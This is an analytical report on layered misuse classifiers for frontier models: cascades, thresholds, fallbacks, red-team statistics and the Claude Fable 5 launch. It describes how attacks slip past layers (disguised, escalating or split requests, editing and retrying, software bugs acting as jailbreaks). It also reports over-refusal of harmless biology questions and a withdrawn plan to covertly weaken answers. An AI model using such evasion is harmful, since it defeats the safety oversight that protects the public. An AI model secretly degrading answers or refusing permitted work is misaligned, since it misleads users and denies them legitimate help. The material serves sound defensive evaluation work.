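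Anthropic had expected this. In a risk report quoted by Axios, it predicted that the 30-day rule would be unpopular and could hurt its business, especially if competitors didn't follow, but called the rule essential for detecting attacks that span multiple requests. A company has little reason to impose such a rule on its best customers unless it believes the rule is needed. But Enterprise Frontier Safeguards weakens part of the argument, because if monitoring works on records in the customer's account, someone still has to keep the records, but it doesn't have to be Anthropic.

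Anthropic also agreed to give eligible customers zero retention on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 until the new system was ready. Until then, it had no stored records for linking these customers' requests, even though it had called such records essential for both models. It may have judged that these customers posed little risk, but someone with stolen credentials could still misuse their accounts.

Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, points out in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) that a system can't detect behaviour over time unless it retains some information. "Zero retention" in these products therefore means that the provider keeps no readable content, and CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* advises buyers to ask whether the term also covers logs, metadata and safety signals. Even a category label stored without the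 prompts can be sensitive. A drug company, for example, would not want a record linking its name to suspected biological weapons work.

Gogia considers the architecture feasible but difficult to verify. Encryption keeps employees from reading the content, but the automated reviewer has to read it unencrypted, so the customer has to trust the reviewer's software. A white paper can describe that software without proving that it is the software running. Sai Deep Tetali, who leads OpenAI's Private Stack team, has proposed technical guarantees to fill this gap. His *Improving Safety with Privacy* discusses confidential computing, which runs software in isolated hardware, and remote attestation, which lets an outsider check what software is running there. The abstract also lists unsolved difficulties, including appeals, incidents and software updates. Updates are difficult because a check on one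 version doesn't cover the next.

OpenAI is running a closed alpha test of Private Inference, a product that applies confidential computing to the model itself. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, announced the test on November 25, according to *OpenAI тестирует ИИ с защитой корпоративных запросов прямо во время обработки*.

Customers who keep their own records also take on more work. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* notes that a regulated firm's security team now has to staff the alert queue. Anthropic's staff can't review the content, so if the monitoring keeps flagging the same harmless work at many banks, Anthropic may find out only if the banks complain.

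### What the companies have published about detection

Neither company's announcement gives the recall, false positive rate or number of confirmed cases for its new system. The self-assessment figures don't provide this information, because they measure how well Claude judges one conversation at a time.

Anthropic's collection of case studies is still the best public evidence that linking records works. The cases show that investigators can connect thousands of accounts, or follow an operation from one session to the next. But Anthropic chose them as its most notable and novel cases and says they aren't typical of misuse, and they can't be used to work out what share of such operations the company misses. Anthropic's own staff could also study the activity in these cases and decide what to do, whereas under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards that job falls to the customer. A bank's security team,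 for example, would see only the bank's own traffic and may never learn that the same attacker tried the same thing at dozens of other companies.

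## Combining the layers, setting thresholds and acting on a flag

The table compares the five versions of the bank fraud across all the layers. "First" marks the earliest layer where the evidence of harm is visible.

| Version | Request classifier | Output classifier | Exchange classifier | Conversation classifier | Cross-conversation monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | First | Visible | Visible | Visible | Visible |
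| Disguised request | Hidden | First | Visible | Visible | Visible |
| Disguised answer | Visible only if the explanation of the disguise stands out | Hidden | First | Visible | Visible |
| Escalation | Hidden | Visible only if one answer contains the whole email | Visible only if one answer contains the whole email | First | Visible |
| Split | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden | First |

"Visible" means only that the layer has the evidence in front of it. The classifier may still miss it.

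An extra layer can help by examining evidence that no other layer has, as cross-conversation monitoring does with the split version. It can also catch attacks that another layer missed despite having the evidence, but this helps less if the two layers tend to miss the same attacks.

### Whether two layers miss the same attacks

Suppose two layers each miss 20% of attacks, and a flag from either one stops the attack. If their misses are independent, 4% of attacks get past both (0.2 × 0.2). More generally, if each layer misses a share $m$ and the correlation between their misses is $\rho$, then

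$$P(\text{both miss}) = m^2 + \rho\, m(1-m)$$

The same reasoning gives the share of harmless exchanges that at least one layer wrongly flags. The last column uses an assumed false positive rate of 0.1% for each layer.

| Correlation between the layers' errors | Attacks missed by both | Harmless exchanges flagged by either |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 0.20% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 0.15% |
| 1 | 20% | 0.10% |

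If the layers' errors are independent, the combined false positive rate is nearly the sum of their separate rates. If the layers fail on the same cases, adding the second one stops no more attacks and wrongly flags no more users. Missed attacks and false positives can be correlated to different degrees, so two layers can also miss the same attacks but wrongly flag different users. The second layer then uses compute and causes more complaints without adding any protection.

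Some correlation between the layers' misses is almost unavoidable, because some attacks are harder for every classifier. Suppose half of all attacks are open and half are disguised, and each of two layers catches every open attack but misses 40% of the disguised ones. Each layer then misses 20% of all attacks. If their misses were independent across all attacks, 4% would get past both layers. But even if their misses are independent among disguised attacks, 16% of disguised attacks get past both, which is 8% of all attacks. Attackers who can try again make this worse, because they drop the approaches that fail and keep the ones that get past both layers.

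Layers that work differently should overlap less. This fits the earlier finding that scores from Cunningham and colleagues' probe and an external classifier (a separate model that reads the text) agreed less than scores from two external classifiers. All were trained on data from the same source, and another classifier of the same family supplied the probe's labels, so the difference probably comes from the probe's access to the protected model's activations. Averaging the probe's score with an external classifier's stopped more attacks than averaging the scores of two external classifiers, and running two external classifiers costs more.

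The researchers chose the weights for each average using the same attacks they tested on, which makes the results look somewhat too good. But equal weights did almost as well for the probe and the external classifier, so this probably matters little. They also measured the correlation between scores, whereas the formula uses the correlation between misses. To calculate the second figure, a team has to count how many attacks get past each layer and how many get past both.

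### Either, both or an average

So far, a flag from either layer has been enough for the provider to act. The provider could instead act only when both layers flag the exchange. In the example with independent errors, this would cut false positives from 0.2% to 0.0001%, but 36% of attacks would get through because at least one layer would miss them.

Averaging the scores falls between these rules. It cancels some of each layer's random error, so the provider can set a lower threshold for the average than for either score alone without flagging more harmless traffic. Two moderately suspicious scores can then trigger a flag that neither would have triggered by itself.

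If a company uses the either-layer rule and allows 0.1% false positives in total, it has to divide that allowance between the layers, and an even split is rarely best. Suppose a stricter output classifier would catch another 3% of attacks but add 0.01 percentage points of false positives, and the company could offset that increase by loosening the request classifier, which would miss another 1% of attacks. The company should make both changes, and keep adjusting the thresholds this way until the next adjustment would miss as many additional attacks as it catches. This comparison should count only attacks that the other layer doesn't catch.

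### A cheap check before an expensive one

OpenAI's topic check and reasoning monitor form a *cascade*, in which a cheap classifier reads everything and passes suspicious exchanges to an expensive one.

Cunningham and colleagues first built a cascade from two language models. The smaller one cost about a third as much to run as the larger one and passed on about 10% of traffic. If running the larger model on one exchange costs 1, the average cost per exchange is

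$$\tfrac{1}{3} + 0.10 \times 1 \approx 0.43$$

The cascade therefore costs about 43% as much as running the larger model on everything, and the first stage accounts for 77% of the cascade's cost. Halving the price of the first stage would lower the 43% to 27%, while halving the number of exchanges it passes on would lower it only to 38%.

For their production system, the researchers replaced the smaller language model with a probe, which uses almost no compute. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, so the cascade used about 5.5% of the compute needed to run that stage on everything, an eighth of what the first cascade used.

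This makes the cost more sensitive to the kind of traffic. Suppose a biology company's requests look suspicious enough that the first stage sends 30% of them to the next stage. The probe cascade would then cost more than five times as much as on ordinary traffic, while the older cascade would cost about 46% more. The probe cascade would still cost less than half as much as the older one, but a provider that had planned for 5.5% of requests reaching the next stage could run short of capacity.

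Attacks that the first stage misses never reach the second, so Cunningham and colleagues set the first stage of their older cascade to flag the vast majority of recorded attacks. In the production system, the final score is a weighted average of the first-stage probe's score (55%) and the second classifier's score (45%), so a low probe score can lead to a miss even after the exchange has reached the second stage.

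| | Single exchange classifier | Two language models | Production system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protected model | Claude Opus 4 | Claude Opus 4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| Traffic passed to the second stage | No second stage | About 10% | About 5.5% |
| Compute (single exchange classifier = 100) | 100 | 19 | 2.3 |
| High-risk vulnerabilities found | 2 in 226,000 queries | 5 in 569,000 | 1 in 198,000 |
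| Refusals on live traffic | 0.038% | 0.036% | 0.050% |

The production system uses about 40 times less compute than the single exchange classifier. The cascade accounts for only part of this reduction. The single classifier ran on an older model, and the newer second-stage model by itself used about a third as much compute.

The evidence that the production system is also more robust is weak. If it were as vulnerable as the cascade of two language models, testers would have found at most one high-risk vulnerability in 198,000 queries nearly half the time. Even if it were as vulnerable as the separate request and output classifiers, which had 13 vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries, testers would have found so few about one time in nine. The results do support the narrower claim that compute fell by a factor of 40 with no sign of lost protection.

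In an estimated 1,736 hours of attempts, no attack got the production system to answer all eight test questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model gives. The bounty programme had found no such attack on the older cascade either, but experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and considerable effort. A bounty programme's failure to find a universal jailbreak therefore doesn't show that none exists.

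The production system also refused about 14 more queries per 100,000 than the older cascade. The comparison is rough, because the 0.05% comes from a *shadow deployment*, in which the classifiers scored a month of live traffic without blocking anything, while the other figures come from the first week after each launch.

### Few harmful exchanges and many flags

Suppose 100 of 10 million exchanges are harmful. A classifier with a flag rate of 0.05% produces 5,000 flags, so even if it catches all 100 harmful exchanges, only 2% of its flags are correct. Self-assessment, with a false positive rate of 1%, would produce about 100,000 false flags, which is too many to use it for blocking.

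Reading 100,000 flagged conversations at five minutes each would take more than 8,000 hours. If the system ranks them by score and severity, reviewers can read the top 1,000 in about 83 hours and leave the rest. Their work then depends much more on how well the system ranks the flags than on how many there are.

A provider can also set several thresholds on the same score and attach a different response to each. The figures in this table are invented.

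| Threshold | Flags | Harmful exchanges among them | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 100,000 | 95 | 0.1% |
| Medium | 5,000 | 80 | 1.6% |
| High | 100 | 40 | 40% |

To decide where blocking should begin, the provider has to compare the harm a block prevents with the trouble it causes. Let $p$ be the probability that a particular exchange is harmful, $H$ the harm that blocking it would prevent, and $C$ the cost of blocking a harmless user. Blocking is worthwhile if

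$$p\,H > (1-p)\,C$$

The choice of threshold should depend on the probability that an exchange near it is harmful, which is lower than the average for all flagged exchanges. Moving from the high threshold to the medium one adds 4,900 flags and catches 40 more harmful exchanges, so about 120 harmless users are blocked for each additional harmful exchange caught. This is worthwhile only if letting a harmful exchange through is more than about 120 times as bad as wrongly blocking a user. Moving from the medium threshold to the low one adds 95,000 flags and catches 15 more harmful exchanges, so letting one through would have to be more than about 6,300 times as bad.

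A ratio in the thousands is hard to defend for bank fraud, since criminals can write fraudulent emails without a model, but it may be reasonable for help with a weapon that could kill thousands of people. A policy that covers both needs a separate threshold for each. The values of $H$ and the number of harmful exchanges are guesses in both cases, but writing them down at least shows which assumption a strict threshold depends on.

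### Matching the response to the certainty

A provider can reduce $C$ as well as raise the threshold. If flagged users get an answer from a weaker model instead of no answer, false positives do less harm, and the provider can tolerate more of them.

| Response | When it fits | What a wrongly flagged user loses |
|---|---|---|
| Log the exchange | Weak evidence that might matter later, together with other flags | Some privacy |
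| Send it for review | Enough evidence to rank near the top of the queue | More privacy, if a person reads it |
| Hand it over to a weaker model | Moderate evidence, where the weaker model can't give much dangerous help | Part of the answer's quality |
| Block it | Strong evidence, or moderate evidence of severe harm | The answer |
| Restrict the account | Several independent signs of misuse, checked by a reviewer | The whole service |

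A single flag should almost never lead to an account restriction. Suppose an innocent user sends 1,000 requests a year, and the classifier wrongly flags 0.05% of harmless requests. If the errors are independent, that user has a 39% chance of at least one false flag. Requiring three flags before a restriction cuts the chance of wrongly restricting that user to about 1.4%. But real errors cluster, and a toxicologist might get three false flags in one morning. Three flags on the same subject should therefore count as little more than one, unless something other than the subject also points to misuse.

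The provider's possible responses depend on which layer raises the flag. If cross-conversation monitoring links the parts of a split task after the user already has them all, the provider can only review the account and restrict it.

Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that users can turn off automatic switching to a weaker model after a flag. The conversation then pauses instead, and the user can edit the message and try again. This helps a nurse whose harmless message was flagged for its wording, but it also lets an attacker try different wordings until one passes. A provider that offers this option should track users who edit and retry unusually often.

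A developer can also respond to a flag by charging for the blocked request. When classifiers block a request before the model has produced any output, Anthropic charges for it if the reason is biology, distillation or frontier AI development, but not if it is cybersecurity. Anthropic says the charge is meant to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards, and that the charged categories are those with its lowest false positive rates as of September 2026. Limiting the charge to these categories reduces the number of innocent people charged for wrongly blocked requests, though some still will be.

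### How Claude Fable 5 launched

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, it accepted many false positives to prevent a rare but severe harm. Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offered only to vetted partners, but adds classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, distillation, and the development of frontier AI models.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models describes what happened after a flag. In the apps, the request went to the latest Opus model, then Claude Opus 4.8, and the user got a notice. By default, the API blocked the request and returned a category for the refusal, but developers could set up a fallback. The conservative settings let Anthropic launch sooner, and it planned to improve the classifiers' precision afterwards.

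In biology, this meant blocking nearly everything. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company did this on purpose and expected many false positives. A broad block doesn't require telling legitimate research from dangerous research, which was the difficulty with the chikungunya application. It is probably also harder to evade, because an attacker has to hide the whole subject and not just the purpose.

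Anthropic had some evidence that the risk was real. In one defensive test, six biologists, each paired with an AI specialist, used the model to plan how to protect crops from a hypothetical engineered disease. Two of the three teams with general microbiologists did better than all three teams with plant disease specialists. The teams finished their plans in 16 hours, and expert graders estimated that the work would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI. The sample was very small, and no team worked without the model, so the time saved is only the graders' estimate. Still, the result suggests that the model can replace some scarce expertise. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 fell short of its threshold for help with novel biological weapons, but that this was much less clear than for earlier models.

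### What the classifiers flagged

Users soon found false positives on questions unrelated to weapons. According to Silicon Canals, tests by The Verge and Business Insider showed that Fable 5 handed questions about mitochondria, mRNA vaccines and basic cancer mechanisms to Opus 4.8. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that "What is protein?" also triggered a switch, although the same question soon got a normal answer.

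Mike Famulare, a scientist at the Institute for Disease Modeling, part of the Gates Foundation's Global Health Division, filed a bug report about Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* reports that the classifier flagged the first turn of essentially every session on his account, including one where he had typed only "hello!".

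Text other than the word may have caused the flag. Anthropic's classifiers check everything the model reads, including stored memory, and Famulare works on infectious diseases. He reported that the context contained no files, tool results or code, but he didn't rule out memory or other text that the product adds. If such text caused the flag, the classifier would have been reacting to his profession. A team that receives a report like this needs a record of the full text the classifier scored, or the team can't tell a bad classifier from a good one that received unexpected input.

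The problem lasted for weeks. Anthropic withdrew the model after a US export control order on June 12 and restored access around the start of July. NDTV Profit's *Claude Fable 5 AI Model Refuses To Explain Caterpillar Metamorphosis Into Butterfly* collects complaints from that time. Users posted screenshots of flags on school biology and on a question about open problems in cancer research. The notice they received said the safeguards were intentionally broad and might flag safe work.

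Anthropic's early figures are much milder. Fortune (2026) reports that at least 95% of Fable sessions ran without any fallback. This figure counts sessions, so it isn't directly comparable with refusal rates per query. If exactly 5% of sessions had a fallback, and each session contained 20 independent requests, about 0.26% of requests would have triggered one. That is about five times the 0.05% that Cunningham and colleagues measured for their production system. The comparison is rough because real sessions vary in length and their flags cluster.

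An average for all users also hides which users are refused most often. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the AI newsletter The Batch, reports outside test results for Fable 5. The model refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions in tests by Vals AI, a company that evaluates models, and about 35% of the tasks in Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks for agents. The biology classifier made the model almost unusable for biologists, though a programmer might never have noticed it.

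### Handing over instead of refusing

Vals AI's results also show how much a fallback can reduce the harm from false positives. On the GPQA Diamond science questions, Fable 5 scored 93.18% when Opus 4.8 answered the questions the classifiers flagged. When Vals AI counted every refusal as a failure, the score dropped to 55.56%. The classifiers must therefore have flagged at least about 38% of the questions.

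This works because the weaker model can answer GPQA questions. A fallback protects the public only where the weaker model can't do the dangerous task, and there it can't do the legitimate version either. The switch therefore made very little difference to students asking about mitochondria, but it left researchers who needed Fable 5's extra ability without it.

Fallbacks also make it harder to tell which model produced an answer. When Opus 4.8 took over in Claude Code, the tool recorded the change in a separate log entry rather than in the answer, so evaluators had to search the logs to separate the two models' results. A provider can avoid this by attaching the model's name to every answer.

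### The safeguard that users couldn't see

Anthropic originally planned a different response for requests about frontier AI development. Fable 5 would still answer, but the system would make the answer less useful without telling the user. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes the original system card's list of methods, which included changing the prompt and adjusting the model's internal activations. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic.

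AI researchers objected within hours. Goldman collected many of their reactions for Fortune in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (2026). Nathan Lambert called the hidden limits "appalling", and Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called them "secret sabotage". Jeremy Howard of Fast AI objected that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while hindering everyone else. Anthropic apologised, conceded it had made "the wrong tradeoff", and replaced the hidden limits with a visible fallback to Opus.

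Secretly weakening the answer to a flagged request may make a classifier harder to evade. Attackers who see a flag know to try something else, whereas those who get a poor answer may not realise that a classifier caused it. But at low base rates most flags are wrong, and people who don't know they were flagged can't appeal or switch tools, and may build on the weakened answer. The provider also loses the complaints that would have helped it find the classifier's errors. Even if this affected only 0.03% of traffic, 10 million requests would include 3,000 secretly weakened answers.

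The objection to hidden limits doesn't apply to the visible safeguards. Interconnects, one of the harshest critics of the hidden limits, accepts that Anthropic was within its rights to use visible filters for biology and cybersecurity, though they were frustrating and seemed very sensitive. Andrej Karpathy, who had recently joined Anthropic, also thought the launch settings were "a little too trigger-happy" and hoped the company would tune them over time.

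### Loosening the biology classifier

Anthropic updated the biology classifier in early August by rewriting its rules to describe harmless uses in more detail, getting comments from internal and external experts, and retraining it on newly generated data. Anthropic reports that the update reduced biology fallbacks by about 85% in its own testing. Raising the threshold instead would also have let through any dangerous requests that the old classifier scored the same as school biology. Flagged biology requests now go to Claude Opus 5, while flagged requests about offensive cybersecurity still go to Opus 4.8.

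Anthropic still blocks some requests that it considers very likely harmless, to leave a safety margin around the dangerous ones. The updated classifier also still hands over dual-use work in virology, toxicology and molecular design, so Anthropic doesn't recommend Fable 5 for professional biology or drug development. For these researchers, Anthropic relies on information from outside the text. Its Life Sciences Verification Program gives life science professionals access to some Claude models with more permissive biology safeguards.

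The company checked that the new classifier would still generally flag harmful and dual-use research, but its announcement gives no recall figure for before or after the change. Outsiders therefore know that the number of fallbacks fell sharply, but not whether the classifier now misses more of the requests it was built to stop.

Anthropic defends the broad launch by saying that the alternative was to hold back the whole model for weeks or months, even from programmers and other users whom the biology classifier rarely affected. That is a reasonable argument for a temporary block with a visible fallback, given how severe the harm could be. It is a weaker excuse for flagging questions about mitochondria, because a school-textbook answer helps nobody build a weapon. Sharma and colleagues had already found in 2025 that adding wrongly refused topics to the allowed list and retraining could reduce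 such errors, so Anthropic could probably have removed many of the most obvious ones before the launch.

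## Testing the layers and keeping them working

Layers can overlap, so a team has to test them together as well as separately. After launch, the team also has to check that every layer is still running.

### The test plan

The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for Evaluating Misuse Safeguards of Frontier AI Systems* (2025) asks developers to first state what their safeguards must achieve. They then describe the safeguards, gather evidence that they are good enough, plan how to reassess them after deployment, and justify their conclusion. Stating the requirement first makes it harder for developers to lower the standard after seeing the results.

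The team should also set every threshold on separate data before the test. For the classifiers, the testing could then go in this order:

1. Run each layer alone on the same recorded attacks and the same harmless conversations, and save its score for every case.
2. Use the saved scores to work out what each pair of layers would catch, and then what all of them would catch together.
3. Count the attacks that only one layer catches and the harmless conversations that only one layer flags.
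4. Run the complete system with blocking switched on, in every product that uses it.
5. Let testers attack the complete system and change their approach whenever it blocks them. Repeat this with one layer removed at a time.

The harmless test conversations should include very long ones and legitimate specialist work, such as fraud analysis. The team should report results for each of these groups separately. It should also record when the protected model refuses on its own, so that it doesn't count those refusals as classifier successes.

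Four layers can be combined in 15 ways, but the team can compare all of them using saved scores from only four runs. Saved scores can't show what a user would have written after a block, so the later steps use the live system.

Step 4 also reveals bugs in the software around the classifiers. During development and red-teaming, Cunningham and colleagues found that such bugs could work as jailbreaks. For example, a bug might cut off part of a message before it reaches the classifier.

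### Reading the results

Suppose a team tests four layers on 1,000 recorded attacks and 10,000 harmless conversations. It then gives testers 500 hours with the complete system and another 500 hours with each layer removed. The figures in this table are invented.

| Layer | Attacks caught | Attacks only this layer caught | Harmless conversations flagged | Harmless conversations only this layer flagged | Working attacks testers found without this layer |
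|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request classifier | 494 | 4 | 12 | 9 | 2 |
| Output classifier | 560 | 10 | 9 | 5 | 5 |
| Exchange classifier | 870 | 80 | 10 | 4 | 14 |
| Conversation classifier | 660 | 60 | 25 | 20 | 9 |
| All four together | 944 | | 47 | | 2 (nothing removed) |

The team could drop the request classifier. It catches nearly half the attacks, but the other layers also catch all but four of those. Without it, the system would wrongly flag 38 harmless conversations instead of 47, and the testers found no more attacks than before. The exchange classifier also scores the prompt before the model answers, so dropping the request classifier might not delay blocking a harmful request. The team should compare when the flags arrive to confirm this.

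The other three layers depend heavily on the exchange classifier. Without it, they still catch 864 of the recorded attacks, but the testers found 14 working attacks instead of two. Replaying the recorded attacks understates the classifier's importance because nobody designed them to exploit its absence.

Whether to keep the output classifier is harder to decide. It adds only ten recorded attacks to those the other layers catch, but testers found five working attacks without it and two with it. If removing it made no difference, a gap at least this large in the same direction would occur about 23% of the time, so the team should test further before dropping it. For the exchange classifier, where testers found 14 working attacks without it and two with it, the probability is about 0.2%.

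The team should remove only one layer at a time and then count again. Ninety attacks were caught by just one layer, either the exchange classifier or the output classifier, but removing both would let through 190 attacks that are now caught. Both classifiers caught the other 100 and the remaining two layers missed them, so the third column doesn't count them for either classifier.

Agreement between two classifiers is a poor measure of what a new layer adds. The 78% figure for Claude's self-assessment mentioned earlier, from *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026), measures agreement with a stronger classifier. A layer that agreed with that classifier completely would be a good, inexpensive substitute for it, but would catch nothing new alongside it. The paper also reports that, since June, self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that other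 methods had not identified, which is a better argument for adding it.

### Testing whole conversations

Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (13 November 2026) is about testing models, but much of its advice also applies to classifiers. It warns that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval [test] behind it". One of its main concerns is single-prompt tests. Ryan, in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, quotes its warning that a model that handles the first message well "may respond inappropriately by the fifth".

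In the post's example, the user gradually presents a romance scam as help for a recently widowed relative who wants a financially secure partner. According to Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, Anthropic recommends having one AI model play the user and respond to the tested model's answers. The tested model fails the whole conversation if any of its answers is inappropriate.

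Failing a test conversation over a single harmful answer suits misuse, because one may be all the user needs. This rule makes longer tests harder to pass, and longer conversations also collect more false flags, so a team should compare systems on conversations of the same length. For a conversation classifier, the team should also record when in the conversation each flag came.

Research by Cisco, which sells security products, suggests that tests with single prompts can also rank systems in the wrong order. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) describes tests of 15 models with about 30,000 single prompts and more than 1,400 conversations. Attacks on Gemini 3 Pro succeeded about 18% of the time with single prompts and 73% over several turns. Attacks on Amazon's Nova 2 Lite succeeded relatively often with single prompts, but over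 several turns they succeeded about 8% of the time, the lowest rate of all the models.

If Cisco divided the conversations evenly, each model had only about 93, so small differences between models could be chance. A rise from 18% to 73% is too large to be explained that way. The study tested models, not separate classifiers, but a team that chose a classifier using only single prompts would run the same risk.

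Many tests in this field also don't cover long conversations. When Cunningham and colleagues compared probes with other classifiers, they cut their recorded attacks to at most 20,000 tokens. That is about the average input length in the Claude traffic described earlier, so the comparison gives little information about much longer conversations.

The November post also recommends measuring needless refusals. It distinguishes tests that observe how a model behaves from tests of whether a change caused a difference. Running a complete system on a set of attacks is the first kind of test. Removing one layer and repeating the run is the second kind, and it shows what that layer contributes.

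Simulated users may not behave like real ones. Anthropic's *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation*, guidance for grant applicants, asks researchers to explain how the two may differ and to check simulated behaviour against actual use where possible. It also advises against testing through the API if the claim is about a consumer chatbot. This matters a great deal for conversation classifiers, because API customers can edit the conversation history they send.

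### Scoring an attack

An attacker can get past a classifier and still receive a useless answer, so Cunningham and colleagues measure how much help the attacker obtained. They first collect answers from a model without safeguards, then use language models to turn these into a *rubric* for each question, a list of the important pieces of information a full answer would contain. Several more model calls are used to check which of those pieces appear in the attacker's answer.

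The attack succeeds on that question if the answer it gets meets at least half as many criteria as the unguarded model's answer. For example, if the unguarded model's answer about the bank fraud met 12 criteria, the attacker's answer would need to meet at least six.

This is much better than counting non-refusals, but counting criteria treats them as equally important. An answer could pass with six obvious points while omitting the one that makes the fraud work, and an answer with only that crucial point would fail. The cut-off also hides near misses. An attack that met five of the 12 criteria on every question would count as having no successes, so a team should publish the range of scores as well as the number of successes. Cunningham and colleagues collected some information about scores above the cut-off by paying testers more for answers with at least 75% of the unguarded model's detail.

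They also gave testers sample questions with their rubrics and found that this improved the submissions. This makes the test stricter, because a real attacker wouldn't have a list of what was missing, but it also encourages testers to concentrate on a few known questions.

The grading models can make mistakes too. Kumari reports that Anthropic cautions that AI graders may favour longer answers or models from the same company, and may rate a harmful answer as safe because it includes a warning. A team should have experts grade a sample, report how often they agree with the grading model, and use a different model for grading from the one it is testing. The sample should include disguised answers, because a grader that can't decode an answer will record a successful attack as a failure.

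Teams also need a measure of how hard the successful attacks were to find. Each common measure depends on how the testers worked.

| Measure | What it describes | What can distort it |
|---|---|---|
| Discoveries per thousand attempts | How often testers found a new working attack | Scripts that send many similar prompts |
| Time to first discovery | How quickly the fastest tester succeeded | The number of testers and discoveries |
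| Discoveries per hour of testing | How much total effort each discovery took | Differences in skill and tools |

Cunningham and colleagues use discoveries per thousand attempts as their main measure because their systems received different amounts of testing. Testers averaged about 114 attempts an hour on their production system. If they had used scripts to send ten times as many variations of the same ideas, the discovery rate could have fallen by 90% without any improvement in the system.

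The only high-risk vulnerability found in that system took 30 hours to discover, the longest time to a first discovery among the four systems in the paper. However, the fastest of many discoveries is likely to be faster than a single one. For example, if discovery times follow an exponential distribution with an average of 60 hours, the fastest of 13 discoveries will take only 4.6 hours on average. The production system's longer time may therefore be partly due to having only one discovery.

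The 30 hours also exclude the time of testers who failed. All the testers together worked about 1,736 hours and made one discovery.

### What no successes can prove

If testers make $n$ independent attempts, each with the same probability $p$ of success, the chance that all of them fail is $(1-p)^n$. The highest value of $p$ that would still produce no successes 5% of the time is the usual 95% upper limit:

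$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. For example, after 1,000 independent attempts with no successes, the true rate is probably below 0.3%.

None of the 198,000 attempts on Cunningham and colleagues' production system produced an attack that worked on all eight questions. The rule would put the success rate below 0.0015% per attempt, but the attempts weren't independent. Trying 1,000 variations of one idea is closer to making one independent attempt than 1,000. The next table uses invented numbers of ideas and testers to show how much the limit depends on what counts as an attempt.

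| What counts as one attempt | Number without a success | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| A query | 198,000 | 0.0015% |
| An idea, with 1,000 variations each | 198 | 1.5% |
| A tester | 20 | 14% |

A company wants to know the chance that one more person with similar skills and time would succeed, and the last row is closest to that. Even 14% may be too low if the testers shared ideas, because their failures would then overlap.

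Testers also learn as they go, and no choice of unit corrects for that. A tester who studies every block might have no chance of success in the first 5,000 attempts and a good chance in the next hundred. The early failures help the tester find the attack, so they are not evidence that later attempts will fail. New testers may also have better methods, as did the experts outside the bounty programme who broke an earlier version of the system. The rule of three applies only to attempts like those already made, and an attacker has good reason to try different ones.

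The rule works much better for false positives, because ordinary users aren't trying to trigger the classifier. To show that a system wrongly flags fewer than 0.1% of harmless conversations, a team would need to test about 3,000 randomly chosen ones and get no flags. If any are flagged, it would need a larger sample.

Anthropic's guidance on wellbeing tests suggests at least 100 different items for complex multi-turn tests and at least 1,000 for simpler single-turn tests. These minimums are sensible for comparing models, but 100 specialist conversations without a false flag would show only that the false-flag rate is probably below 3%. The conversations should also come from many specialists, because one person's false flags tend to cluster.

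### Trial runs on live traffic

Before a new classifier blocks anyone, a team can test it on live traffic in a shadow deployment while the existing safeguards keep working. Cunningham and colleagues ran a month-long trial of this kind, which measured the flag rate and how much traffic would reach the second stage. A company needs the second figure to plan its computing capacity.

Reviewers should concentrate on cases where the old and new classifiers disagree. If each flags 5,000 of 10 million exchanges, and 4,000 of those are flagged by both, they disagree on 2,000. A team can read those in a few weeks to see what the change would gain and lose.

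A trial can't measure recall well. If one in 100,000 unflagged exchanges is harmful, a random sample of 3,000 of them has about a 97% chance of containing no harmful ones. The team can instead plant attacks in the traffic and count how many the new classifier flags, but this measures recall only on attacks the team already knows about.

The trial also can't show how people respond to being blocked. If every flagged user rewords the request twice and is flagged both times, the number of flags will triple after launch. A provider can limit the damage by switching on blocking for a small share of users first.

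### Drift and coverage

A classifier's error rates can change after launch even if nobody changes the classifier. Users may bring new kinds of work, developers may build new products, and attackers learn to evade detection. This gradual change is called *drift*.

Rerunning the same test set every week helps to explain changes in the flag rate on live traffic. If the results on the test set change, something in the system has changed, perhaps the template around the text or the length at which a product cuts it off. If they stay the same while the live flag rate changes, the traffic has probably changed. With 10 million exchanges a day and a flag rate of 0.05%, chance alone would usually move the daily count by no more than about 140 from 5,000. Real flags cluster, so the normal range is wider, but a lasting rise to 6,000 would need an explanation.

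A falling flag rate is hard to interpret because it could mean that abuse has dropped or that attackers have learned to avoid flags. A layer that detects misuse in a different way can help distinguish the two. Zhang and colleagues report that self-assessment has also helped Anthropic improve its other classifiers.

The weekly test set also becomes less useful over time, because developers keep adjusting the system until it passes. Cunningham and colleagues warn that relying only on synthetic tests can lead to overfitting, and they recommend regular red-teaming by people. Developers also need to retest the whole system when they replace the protected model, particularly if one layer is a probe on the old model's activations.

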